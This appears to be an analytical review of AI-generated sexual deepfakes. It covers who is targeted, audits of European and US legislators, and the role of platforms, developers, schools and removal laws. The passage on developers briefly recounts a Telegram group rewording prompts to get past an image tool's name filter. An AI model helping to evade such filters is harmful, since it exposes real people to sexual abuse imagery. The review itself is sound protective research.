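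The figure also doesn't show how many of the boys faced fakes. Most sextortion has relied on pictures that the victim was persuaded to send, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes extortion with fakes mainly as something gangs might do. Flynn and colleagues interviewed people who had already experienced it. One man refused to undress on a video call with a stranger. The stranger then took a shirtless photograph from the man's Facebook page, turned it into a sexual picture and sent it to one of his friends when he would not pay. Before AI, his refusal to undress would probably have ended the attempt. A woman received fakes of herself and a demand for money after a friendly, non-sexual video call.

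In both cases the extortionist still had to make contact, and the threat depended on the victim's list of friends, but neither victim had to respond to a sexual approach. If extortionists increasingly use fakes, sexual approaches should matter less and the share of girls among victims should rise. Report Remove could test this by recording whether the image in each case was real or fake.

### Motives and targets compared

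The table leaves out political motives because politically motivated offenders choose people for their public position. Each rating reflects both how much evidence there is and how directly that evidence links the motive to the choice of target.

| Motive | Likely target | Relationship to the offender | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual interest | Women and girls whom the offender finds attractive | Friend, classmate, acquaintance or partner, as well as celebrities | Moderate. Reddit posts and school cases agree, but offenders in surveys seldom give it as their main reason |
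| Revenge or control | The person who left, rejected or angered the offender | Current or former partner, or someone who turned him down | Moderate. Partners are the most common targets in the largest survey, and the interviews explain why |
| Amusement and friends' approval | Male friends in joke images, or girls and women whom the group knows | Friend, classmate or a contact of someone in the group | Moderate for the motive, weak for the sex of the target |
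| Curiosity about the technology | Anyone whose photograph is to hand | Probably someone the offender knows | Weak. Offenders often give this reason, but its effect on their choice is an inference |
| Money | Boys and young men who answer a stranger's approach | Stranger met online | Strong for reports by British under-18s, weak for extortion with fakes |

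## Public visibility and the abuse of women in public life

Offenders with a political motive target people for the position they hold. Parliaments are a good place to study this targeting because their members' names are public. Most auditors start from abusive websites and can count only the people they find there. An auditor who starts from a list of members can also identify those who do not appear on the sites, and so calculate the shares of women and men who do.

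Members of parliament publish an official portrait as a routine part of the job, as Shultz notes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), so they differ little in this kind of exposure. Differences in their risk should therefore depend less on how many pictures they post than on who they are and how well known they are.

### An audit of 27 parliaments

Shultz carried out the audit for Agora Digitale Transformation, a think tank in Berlin. From 16 to 20 July 2026, Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 sitting members of the EU's national parliaments on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women in public life. They made up about 94% of all members of the lower or single chambers. The audit left out non-binary members and those outside any party because there were too few for statistical analysis. Shultz used Google's search tools and did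 not download any images. Thirty-six of the sites returned a match.

Shultz also searched for 100 invented names to check whether such sites return results for any name. Seven belonged to real adult performers, and the rest returned nothing. The lack of other matches is reassuring but not conclusive, because a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce none in a test of this size. The seven shared names are a bigger problem, since most performers are presumably women and 7% is close to the rate that Shultz found for female members. But chance matches would affect backbenchers and ministers alike, and would not include a politician's biography and portrait.

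The audit counted 138 women from 22 countries and nine men. Saliou (2026) gives the rates as 7.3% of women and 0.2% of men in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*. Men outnumber women in these parliaments by more than two to one, so if offenders had chosen targets regardless of sex, about 100 of the 147 would have been men.

Shultz then used a regression to separate the effects of sex, age, political orientation, migration background, prominence (current or former cabinet office or party leadership) and whether the country had a specific law on deepfakes. Sex was by far the strongest predictor, while having a deepfake law made no visible difference. Among the women, those in senior office had substantially higher predicted exposure than their junior colleagues.

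### What "33 times" means

Shultz's headline is that women are 33 times as likely as men to be "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. The figure is an odds ratio. The published rates imply about 1,890 women and 3,980 men. Among the women, 138 turned up in the search and about 1,752 did not, so their odds were 138 to 1,752. The men's odds were 9 to about 3,973. Without any adjustment, the two measures are:

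odds ratio = (138 ÷ 1,752) ÷ (9 ÷ 3,973) ≈ 35

ratio of rates = (138 ÷ 1,890) ÷ (9 ÷ 3,982) ≈ 32

The odds ratio is larger because it compares those who turned up with those who didn't, rather than with the whole group, and noticeably fewer women didn't turn up than there were women in total. The two measures nearly agree when an outcome is rare, so reading 33 as "33 times as likely" is only slightly misleading here. The error is larger when the outcome is common. If half of the women and a tenth of the men turned up, women would be five times as likely to do so, but the odds ratio would be nine.

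Shultz's figure is probably lower than 35 because of the type of regression. Ordinary logistic regression tends to exaggerate differences when one group has very few cases, and it would have given an infinite odds ratio if the cases had included no men. Shultz applied a correction by the statistician David Firth, which keeps such estimates finite. In a simple comparison of two groups, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts, which alone lowers 35 to 33. Adjusting for age, party and other factors therefore seems to have changed little.

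Nine men are too few to give a precise ratio, and the unadjusted odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 68. Even 18 would be a very large effect, far outside what the surveys of the general public found.

### Depicted in, or associated with

Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that only 38 of the 147 politicians appeared in fake images or videos that were still online. Fewer than ten of the depictions may have been made with ordinary photo editing instead of AI.

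Many of the other politicians were on what Shultz calls gateway pages, which combine a politician's name, biography and ordinary photographs with a link to a nudify tool. Some pages rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). A gateway page encourages abuse, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the tool on the woman's photographs. Its operator presumably chose names that visitors search for, which is a commercial decision and requires no particular interest in the woman.

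The remaining category is leftover entries in Google's index. Some point to material that a site has deleted. Others may never have led to such material, because sites sometimes use famous names just to attract search traffic. Eight of the nine men appeared only in these entries.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, repeated the exercise for the European Parliament, and their results show how much the count depends on the definition. Between 26 and 30 September, they searched 200 sites for all 720 members. They counted 50 members, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women.

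| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A fake sexual image or video still online | 8 |
| A gateway page | 22 |
| Another live result for the name, such as a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search entry that no longer leads to anything findable | 37 |
| A search entry from a site that has been shut down | 26 |

The rows add up to 104 because many members fall into several of them. The first three rows must cover between 22 and 41 different people, so between 9 and 28 of the 50 members were counted only because of leftover entries. All eight members in the first row are women. Counting only these eight, the share of affected women falls from one in six to roughly one in 35.

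*Cerca de 50 eurodeputados aparecem em pornografia "deepfake"* (2026), from the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, omits this distinction and describes all 50 members as appearing in deepfake images.

The stricter count can miss fakes, though. New York prosecutors had seized 12 deepfake sites about two weeks before the search, so the first row excludes anything on them. Name searches also miss fakes that nobody has labelled with a name and, like all content audits, fakes that stay private. Eight members had a fake that anyone could still find by name that week, and these sites had used the names of 50 in some way. The number of members with a sexual fake anywhere is unknown, but is probably above eight.

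Counting only live fakes does not narrow the gap between the sexes. In the national parliaments, at most one of the 38 politicians with live fakes can have been a man, because the other eight men appeared only in leftover entries. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would therefore rise from 32 to at least 78, but this figure is unreliable because it depends on a single man.

### The US Congress in 2024

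The method comes from an earlier American audit, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, by the American Sunlight Project, a research and advocacy group that works on disinformation. The project searched 11 deepfake sites in early November 2024 and found 35,239 mentions of 26 members of Congress, 25 women and one man. That was nearly one in six of the women in Congress and one of the 386 men.

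The project reported that women's risk was 70 times men's. Dividing women's rate by men's gives about 61, while the odds ratio is about 73, so the published figure was probably also an odds ratio. The table compares the three audits, with ratios calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Audit | Sites | Women | Men | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio (range allowed by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
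| US Congress, November 2024 | 11 | 25 (16%) | 1 (0.3%) | 61 | 73 (10 to over 500) |
| National parliaments in the EU, July 2026 | 160 | 138 (7.3%) | 9 (0.2%) | 32 | 35 (18 to 68) |
| European Parliament, September 2026 | 200 | 46 (17%) | 4 (0.9%) | 18 | 22 (8 to 62) |

The ranges overlap, so the fall from 73 to 22 is not evidence that the gap is closing. The percentages can't show a trend either, because the lists of sites and the definitions differ. Counts also depend on the date of the search. USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024) reports that material about 14 of the 26 members disappeared within 48 hours of the project warning them. The project also acknowledged that common names could have inflated its counts.

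### Fame multiplied by gender

Men face a lower risk of image-based abuse than women in the same offices, so visibility alone doesn't explain the risk. Male politicians are still the subjects of many deepfakes. Tampa Free Press' *The digital double* describes a count of 156 deepfakes of American officials, of every kind, 90 of which depicted Donald Trump. One in five cabinet members had been the subject of a deepfake, compared with 1.6% of the House of Representatives. For deepfakes in general, then, prominence matters a great deal and being a man gives no protection.

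Women's disadvantage grows as abuse becomes more sexual. Jarman found that men and women in politics receive similar amounts of general hostility, but women receive nearly twice as much gender-based hostility as men do. In the audits of sexual fakes, the gap is more than tenfold.

The chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of potential offenders and p is each one's probability of acting. Fame raises N, and the target's sex changes p. For small risks the result is close to N multiplied by p, so fame multiplies the risk a person's sex has already set. In an invented example, a junior woman has a 6% risk and a junior man 0.2%, and a cabinet post makes each known to three times as many potential offenders. Her risk rises by about 11 percentage points, to 17%, and his by about 0.4 points, to 0.6%.

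This agrees with Shultz's finding on senior women, but the audit can't confirm that prominence has the same effect for men. If a tenth of the men held senior posts and those posts tripled their risk, about two of the nine affected men would be senior. If the posts made no difference, about one would be, and nine men are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

Women are more likely to be targeted partly because deepfake sites have a mostly male audience and a sexual image carries a greater stigma for a woman. The tools also contribute, since many nudify apps do not work on pictures of men, according to an article by Shultz for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). An operator who earns money from links to such an app has little reason to build gateway pages for men. Part of the gap between women and men in the audits therefore reflects what the software can do, although its makers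 presumably built it for the customers they expected.

The audits show that among women who are all somewhat known, the better known are at greater risk. Similarly, a large share of the fakes on 4chan depicted a small number of celebrities. The audits can't show how much more risk a politician runs than a private woman, because a man who makes a fake of a colleague rarely labels it so that search engines can find it.

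### Fakes meant to silence

Shultz and colleagues write that the aim of such abuse is to humiliate women, silence them and push them out of public roles. Their audits can't establish this, because they record where a name appears and not why someone put it there. Much of the material on deepfake sites probably serves the sexual interest of visitors, who may not care about the woman's politics. An offender who wants to silence a woman has to make sure that she, or the people whose opinion she depends on, will see the fake. Evidence of silencing therefore has to come from sources other than the audits.

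*How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) describes the case of Julie, a 31-year-old journalist in Rio de Janeiro who had long received hateful replies to her political opinions on X. In early 2026, more than 20 accounts began replying to her with fake nudes of her made with Grok. Only three had more than a thousand followers. The accounts followed the same accounts and seemed to have prepared their replies, and Julie concluded that they were a coordinated network of fake profiles. This is her own interpretation, and nobody has identified the people behind the accounts. But when accounts that attack a woman's opinions post fake nudes in replies to her, private gratification is an unlikely explanation.

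Politicians report similar abuse. According to Saliou, Emma Fourreau, a French member of the European Parliament, complained in July that accounts belonging to political opponents had manipulated her image. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that Penny Mordaunt, a former British cabinet minister, learned that somebody had put her face and those of other female MPs into explicit videos, and called it "deliberately humiliating and violent". Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Fact check*, name Kamala Harris, Claudia Sheinbaum, Ursula von der Leyen and the Pakistani politician Azma Bukhari among those targeted. These reports cover prominent cases and don't show how common such attacks are.

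The broadest evidence on journalists and activists comes from *Tipping Point*, a survey that UN Women published in 2026. According to the research team's article in The Nerve, 641 women journalists, human rights defenders and activists in 119 countries took part in late 2025, and generative AI and nudify tools are becoming part of deliberate efforts to silence them. The team also found alarming rates of self-censorship and diagnosed mental health problems. Because the survey included only women, it can't show how their experience compares with that of men in the same jobs. Julie Posetti, who co-wrote *Tipping Point*, adds in The Persistent's *A new movement wants to silence women in public life* that online violence has spilled over into harm offline.

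What a woman speaks about also seems to matter. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) cites research on sexual deepfakes used against activists who campaign against sexual violence. Jarman found that women politicians face more gender-based hostility the further they depart from what people expect of women. In The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, Sophie Maddocks, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that women who speak in public are more likely to suffer digital sexual violence because others want to shame them back into silence. In terms of target congruence, the offender is responding to something about the woman that provokes him, and her visibility only brings it to his attention.

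Governments may also be involved. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) treats gendered disinformation as a security threat and notes that authoritarian regimes often use it to undermine women who lead the opposition. Gendered disinformation includes far more than sexual fakes, and the paper's argument is about strategy and includes no count of cases.

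Image-based abuse of women in public life predates AI. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* cites a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, in which 42% had faced humiliating or sexual images of themselves online. Real recordings can cause the same harm. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a legislative race in Virginia after a Republican operative gave the *Washington Post* recordings of her and her husband having sex on a livestream. She later heard from young women who had decided not to run for office because they feared something similar.

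It is less clear whether the abuse drives women out of politics. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics who had suffered digital violence had considered leaving politics completely. Jarman, however, found that women were significantly less likely than men to leave office in response to hostility, and tended instead to campaign for a different office. The findings are compatible, since many people consider leaving and then stay. Both also concern women already in politics, so they would miss any effect on women who never stand, which Gibson's experience suggests may be the main one.

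### Age, party and ethnicity

In the Congress audit, younger members were somewhat more likely to be targets, and party and state made no difference. The age effect would follow if sexual interest drives much of the material, but younger politicians may also have more photographs online.

The project found no party effect, but with only 25 affected women, it could have detected only large differences. If 13% of 100 congresswomen from one party and 22% of 50 from the other had been affected, a gap that size would still arise by chance about one time in six if both parties faced the same risk. Shultz and colleagues list seven political groups in the European Parliament with affected members, from The Left to the nationalist Patriots. This shows that members across the political spectrum are at risk, but not that the risk is equal, because 50 affected members would be spread across most groups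 even if offenders strongly preferred some of them.

Ethnicity is the hardest to assess. Nina Jankowicz, who runs the American Sunlight Project and has herself been a target of sexual deepfakes, believes that women of colour in public life are at particular risk. The project looked at members' self-identified ethnicity, but splitting 25 women into several ethnic groups leaves only a few in each. Shultz had more cases but a poorer measure, a program that guesses national origin from names, and acknowledges the difficulty of applying one measure across 27 countries. A Black member with a Dutch surname would probably count as having no migration background. Such mistakes make groups look more alike than they are, so the audit could find little or no difference even if offenders targeted minority women much more often.

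## Which victims have capable guardians

Routine activity theory predicts more abuse, and longer-lasting abuse, where no capable guardian is present. A minister has staff, lawyers and journalists who will act if somebody publishes a sexual fake of her, while most private people have nobody like that. This protection should offset part of the risk that comes with fame, but in the parliamentary audits, women in senior office were still more exposed than backbenchers.

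Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-generated intimate imagery into 11 kinds, including image models, app stores, search engines and payment processors. Each has an operator who could refuse to help abusers. Friends, teachers, police officers and helpline staff are also possible guardians. Some guardians act only if they recognise the person in the picture or if somebody complains, so they tend to protect people who are well known or well informed. Others can act without knowing who the victim is.

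### Before the image exists

The developer of an image model can stop a fake before anyone makes it. Some developers began by blocking the names of famous people. In 2023, OpenAI blocked requests to its image generator DALL-E 3 that named a public figure. Such filters are easy to evade. When sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, the technology site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members reworded their requests to get past the name filter on a Microsoft image tool. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. No private person could expect that protection.

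A name filter can't protect private people. There are too many of them to list, they share names, and an offender who uploads a photograph doesn't have to type a name. Software that compares the photograph with a gallery of famous faces can't protect them either. To cover them, the developer would need a gallery of everyone's face, which would itself invade people's privacy.

Filters of this kind also change the mix of victims. On the 4chan board, about three requests in four were for private people. If 1,000 requests with that mix went to a tool whose filter stops 80% of those for celebrities, the filter would block 200 of the 250 celebrity requests and none of the other 750. The share of fakes that show private people would rise from 75% to 94%, although the number of those fakes would stay at 750.

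A developer can instead make the tool refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. The tool then doesn't need to recognise the person, so a nurse gets the same protection as a film star. X placed limits of this type on Grok on 14 January 2026.

Even famous people can't count on developers to protect them. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, reports in *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) that Grok gained a video feature with a "Spicy" setting in August 2025, and that reporters got sexual images of public figures from it on first use. Developers who publish a model for download lose most of their control over it. Shultz cites research by AI Forensics on a large model-sharing platform, where the most popular image-editing tools immediately carried out requests to undress people. An estimated 95% of these attempts targeted women.

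App stores, advertising platforms and payment firms can act without knowing anything about the victim. If a payment processor drops a nudify site, it equally protects everyone the site's customers might have targeted. These companies have been slow to act. Shultz reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that the trade in sexual fakes still depends on mainstream app stores, search engines and payment processors. American state attorneys general have written to payment processors and search engines about the trade, and in December 2026 the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools.

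### Two tests of what platforms do

Once someone posts a fake, the platform hosting it becomes the most important guardian, because only the platform can remove the picture immediately. In July 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled on two AI-generated images of nude women resembling public figures, one American and one Indian.

Meta had removed the American image from Facebook automatically. Its staff had already added the picture to a bank of known violating images, and software takes down any new post that matches one. The Indian image was on Instagram. A user reported it as pornography, but nobody reviewed this within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed the report. The system also closed the user's appeal, and Meta removed the picture only after the user took the case to the Board.

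When the Board asked why the Indian image was not in the bank, Meta said it had relied on press reports to add the American one. The Board found this worrying because many victims are not in the public eye. They must either accept that the images will spread or find and report every copy themselves.

Both women were famous, so fame alone did not bring protection. The American woman had press coverage that Meta's staff noticed. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but under the general practice Meta described, a private person's picture would almost never have entered the bank without a report.

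*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), an audit by Li Qiwei and colleagues, tested how X handled reports of nude images. The team used AI to generate 50 nude images of invented people, posted them from its own accounts, and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 in more than three weeks.

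Chance can't explain a difference of 25 removals to none, although with so few images the true removal rate for nudity reports could have been as high as about 12%. The most likely explanation is the law. An American platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks being liable for the infringement itself, but in 2024 it faced no comparable risk for ignoring a report of intimate-image abuse. Copyright is still a poor substitute for a law against such abuse. It normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it helps a woman whose former partner posts her selfies more than one whose picture a friend took, and it is often unclear who owns the rights in a fake.

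Since May 2026, American law has set platforms a deadline for removing intimate images too, with a fine for missing it. Researchers could repeat the audit to see whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike, but they would probably need real volunteers, because the new right belongs to the person in the picture.

### Removal duties and bans in late 2026

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers AI fakes as well as real pictures, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, Snapchat,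 TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). Victims who get no response within 48 hours can complain to the agency, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. A complaint helps the agency act against the platform but may not get the picture removed.

Britain passed a similar duty into law on 29 April 2026. According to the summary in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), platforms must take images down as soon as reasonably practical and within 48 hours of a report. The summary gives no start date for the duty. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says the Act took effect on 29 June, but British governments often bring parts of an Act into force at different times. On 9 September Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against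 intimate images and deepfakes. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the duty also applies to search services, and people who defy an Ofcom decision about intimate images can face criminal liability.

The Act also makes it a crime to make or supply a nudification tool. The European Union has gone further in restricting these tools but has set no removal deadline. Its ban, an amendment to the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

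| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the rule | Intimate images on platforms, real or fake | The same images, and nudification tools | AI systems that make such images |
| What sets it in motion | A request from the victim | A report, or the supply of a tool | Selling, releasing or using such a system |
| Deadline for removing an image | 48 hours | 48 hours | None |
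| Maximum penalty for a company | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide revenue | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The British figure comes from UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026), and the European one from Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Removal duties protect only people who know about the image, and that protection starts late. Suppose a post gets half of its total views on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. Removing it 48 hours after it goes up prevents a quarter of the views. If the victim needs three days to find it and the platform then takes the full 48 hours, about 97% of the views have already happened. Removal does far more good on dedicated deepfake sites, where a video can attract visitors for years, but their operators are the least likely to comply.

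A rule about identical copies is also less effective against fakes. If a platform removes a leaked photograph and blocks its copies, the offender may have nothing else to post. An offender with a nudify tool can make a new picture for a few cents, and the copy-detection software will have no record of it. The British plan for a register of image fingerprints, which would let a victim report a picture once and have many platforms block it, has the same weakness.

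The EU ban applies at an earlier stage, to the AI system itself, and doesn't depend on who the victim is. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers tools intended for making intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers general tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their providers have not built in reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. None of these safeguards requires the provider to know who is in the picture.

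The ban covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, so it would not apply to partly nude pictures that show neither, such as Grok's images of people in underwear or swimwear. The AI Act has also exempted purely personal use since its adoption in 2024, so a pupil who makes a fake at home is probably subject only to national criminal law.

Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The figure comes from an analysis for Green members of the European Parliament by Agora Digitale Transformation, the think tank behind the parliamentary audits. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million from the EU. Only a site governed by Estonian law appeared to have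 gone. One afternoon is too short a test of a law, but this is what one would expect if regulators can easily reach only companies in their own territory. The Austrian MEP Lena Schilling, herself a past target of deepfakes, compared a ban without enforcement to a speed limit without cameras.

### Search results that outlast a site

A search engine can protect a victim by delisting pages that use her name, even if it can't remove them. Shultz tested this with a large deepfake site that the authorities seized in June 2026. More than a month later, Google still returned 47 records from the site in searches for the names of national parliamentarians. When Shultz and colleagues repeated the search in late September, the site still turned up for ten members of the European Parliament.

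Such an entry no longer leads to a picture, so it does much less harm than a fake that is still online. But it still shows a woman's name next to a deepfake site's, where an employer, a journalist or her children may see it. European data-protection law gives her the right to have it erased, but Shultz and colleagues point out that this right applies to one address and one person at a time. Members of parliament, who have offices and lawyers, had either failed to get these entries removed or not tried. A private person is unlikely to do better, although she is also less likely to have a page under her name.

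The seizures themselves worked better. New York prosecutors took over a group of deepfake sites in September. Shultz counted eight domains and found that the action ended the exposure of 19 national parliamentarians, without each of them having to file a complaint. Seizing a site also removes fakes of people who have never heard of it.

What happens after a site closes is harder to measure because makers may move elsewhere, as many did when Reddit closed its deepfake forum. Shultz describes makers going underground since the latest closures, and cites the research company Open Measures, which found that daily activity on 4chan's requests board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May. When a fake moves from a public site to a private chat, the audits no longer include it. Its victim may be better off because fewer people see it, but researchers will wrongly count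 her as safe.

### Friends, schools, police and helplines

Friends of the offender are often the first to know about the images. Some join in, as in the group that edited pictures of a member's former girlfriend. Others, like some of the bystanders who posted on Reddit, are unsure whether to warn the victim. A friend who has seen the picture can stop the offender or warn the victim without the help of any law or platform. Victims have no such guardian when the maker never shows the images to anybody.

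Schools are unusually well placed to protect victims because staff usually know both the victim and the pupil who made the image. They can separate the two and end the matter by talking to parents, without confiscating anything. The IPU cites a joint investigation, published in April 2026, that identified incidents at schools in 28 countries, which means many schools have had reason to act. This count is weak evidence of how well schools respond, since journalists hear mainly about cases that went badly. Because the offenders are often children too, schools and police must also decide how severely to punish them.

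Few victims go to the police. The IPU cites figures from the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for adults, showing that only 4% of people who report abuse through helplines also report it to the police. The figure dates from 2023, before much of the recent legislation, and leaves out victims who go to the police without calling a helpline. Some victims have particular reasons to avoid the police. A woman with insecure immigration status, for example, may fear deportation.

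Hung interviewed 20 social workers, police officers, prosecutors and lawyers in Taiwan about what happens when victims come forward. Taiwan had rewritten four laws in 2023 to define intimate images, punish those who share them and require platforms to take them down. The practitioners still said that public victim-blaming discourages reporting, laws overlap without fitting together, agencies coordinate poorly, and slow procedures add to the harm. They also doubted that victims got adequate compensation or support.

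Digital evidence was a particular difficulty. Much of the abuse takes place in encrypted messaging apps, so police often depend on victims for screenshots and chat records. Someone who has received a threat can provide these, but a woman who has only heard from a colleague that a fake of her is going round a group chat has nothing to hand over. Interviews with 20 professionals can't establish how common these failures are, and Hung didn't interview victims. But the interviews do explain how most victims in a country can go without a guardian even when the law provides one.

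Children have better guardians than adults in one respect, because American platforms must report apparent sexual images of children to a national clearing house, whether or not anyone has complained. Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make such images, in some cases after reports from X. Platforms have no such duty for images of adults, including famous ones, who usually have to find the picture and complain themselves.

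Helplines can advise people who have no proof or suspect, or who don't want the police involved. But some firms sell false help to frightened people. The FTC (2026) announced in October that a court had temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which the agency accuses of misleading customers into believing that it would identify their extortionists and end the threats.

### Do specific laws lower exposure?

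In Shultz's audit of national parliaments, members in countries with a specific law on deepfakes were no less exposed than members elsewhere. Shultz attributes this to a lack of enforcement, not to a failure of the laws themselves. Italy's deepfake offence, for example, dates only from October 2025. Police can act only if the victim complains, and the offence covers the person who spreads the image but not those who supply the tools. Shultz's explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't measure enforcement, and several other explanations fit the result equally well.

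The audit may have been too small to detect an effect. If half of the roughly 1,890 women in it were in countries with a law, and the laws cut their risk by a quarter, about 8.3% of women in countries without a law would be found to be targets, compared with 6.3% in countries with one. A gap of that size would reach the usual standard of statistical significance less than half the time. The real chance of detecting it was even lower, because members of one parliament share the same law, press and language, so the comparison is closer to one between 27 countries than one between individuals.

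An audit counts whatever is online on the day of the search, including material from before a law existed, so a law could halve the number of new fakes and leave the total almost unchanged for a year or more. Most of the matches also weren't fakes. A law against distributing sexual deepfakes doesn't clearly forbid a page that puts a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudify tool, and it can't remove a leftover search entry.

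Causation may also run the other way. Lena Gumnior, a member of the German parliament, told the IPU that public scandals often drive change. If countries pass laws because offenders have already targeted their politicians, they will start with more exposure than other countries, and even an effective law could bring them down only to the average. Large countries may also be more likely both to pass such laws and to have politicians whom people abroad search for.

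Finally, the audit covers the offenders whom national law reaches least. Someone who runs a site from another continent has little to fear from an Italian prosecutor. The law might deter a student in Milan from making fakes of classmates, because he is easier to trace, but that would not change anything on the sites that Shultz searched. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether such laws protect private people.

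South Korea's experience seems more hopeful. In 2024 journalists and campaigners exposed Telegram channels that traded sexual fakes of students, teachers and soldiers, one with a reported 220,000 subscribers. Parliament responded by raising the maximum sentence to seven years and making it a crime to possess or view such images. Kim Nam-hee, a member of the parliament, told the IPU that the circulation of illegal deepfakes had since measurably declined. But she gave no figures in the IPU's account, and she is not a neutral judge of a law her own parliament passed. Fear of prosecution could also have moved the trade to places where it is harder to count.

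### Who is chosen, and who fares worse

Platforms that remove images, search engines, the police and helplines mostly act after the offender has made his choice. They can influence that choice only if he expects them to act, and he has little reason to. Suppose that 30% of victims learn of a fake, 4% of those go to the police, and half of these reports lead to punishment. The offender then has a 0.6% chance of being punished. The 4% is a figure for helpline users and the other figures are invented, but the chance is small under any realistic assumptions. Making discovery likely would deter him more than doubling the sentence would.

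Guardians who act before an image is made have a clearer effect, but mostly on the number of victims. Effective limits on Grok's image editor from the start would have protected all kinds of people. Weak guardianship would predict who is targeted only if some people were better protected than others when the abuser chose a victim.

Name filters protect celebrities more than other people. Personal circumstances may also leave some victims less protected than others. An offender who knows his victim often knows whether she has somebody to turn to. A man whose partner depends on him for her right to stay in the country can reasonably expect her not to call the police, and an extortionist looks for a boy too ashamed to tell his parents. No study seems to have asked offenders whether this affected whom they chose. Flynn and colleagues' interviews suggest that many chose their victim because of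 a grudge or as a joke.

There is much stronger evidence that weak guardianship makes the abuse last longer and do more damage. When a team reported pictures on X in 2024, the form it used determined whether they were removed within about a day or not at all. Public figures have an advantage. A warning from the American Sunlight Project was enough to make material about many members of Congress disappear, but no campaign group searches the internet on behalf of a small-town teacher. Public figures' advantage is still limited because it depends on publicity and came after the fakes had circulated.

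Because one incident can lead to another, a guardian who fails after the first may help determine who is targeted next.

Countries and individual schools are adopting new protections at different times, so researchers could measure the effect of guardians. They could survey the same people before and after each change and compare them with people whose country or school had not yet acted. They would have to count new victims separately from repeat victims. If stronger guardians reduced only repeat abuse, routine activity theory would explain how long abuse lasts better than it explains who is targeted.

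## How threat models and safeguards should weight risk

A developer, regulator or school with limited money and staff has to decide whom to protect first. Security specialists record such decisions in a threat model, a structured account of who might harm whom, by what means, and what defences exist. Current assessments of AI risk list the groups targeted with AI-generated intimate imagery but don't weight the risk to each, so a reader can't tell whether to protect film stars or schoolgirls first.

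### How risk assessments describe victims

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the broadest of these assessments. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) single out sexual deepfakes as a concern and identify women and girls as the main victims. They also mention abused partners, and pupils whose classmates use nudify apps. They don't compare the risks to these groups or separate public figures from private people, and they acknowledge that data on the frequency and severity of the abuse are limited. They cite 2.2% from the ten-country survey as the share of people who had intimate images of them generated, but the share for creation alone was 1.2%.

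Much of Bengio and colleagues' discussion of countermeasures concerns tools that help people recognise a fake, such as detectors, warning labels and watermarks. These do little for a girl whose classmates are passing round a nude picture that they all know to be fake, and Bengio and colleagues accept that detection alone can't solve the problem. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why by distinguishing two harms. A fake harms its viewers if it deceives them, but it harms its subject whether or not anyone believes it, because somebody has used her likeness without her consent. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited papers on defences against deepfakes and found that 34 didn't mention sexual imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none proposed a defence designed for it. Their search terms, which included "detection" and "watermark", favoured papers about recognising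 fakes, which partly explains this result.

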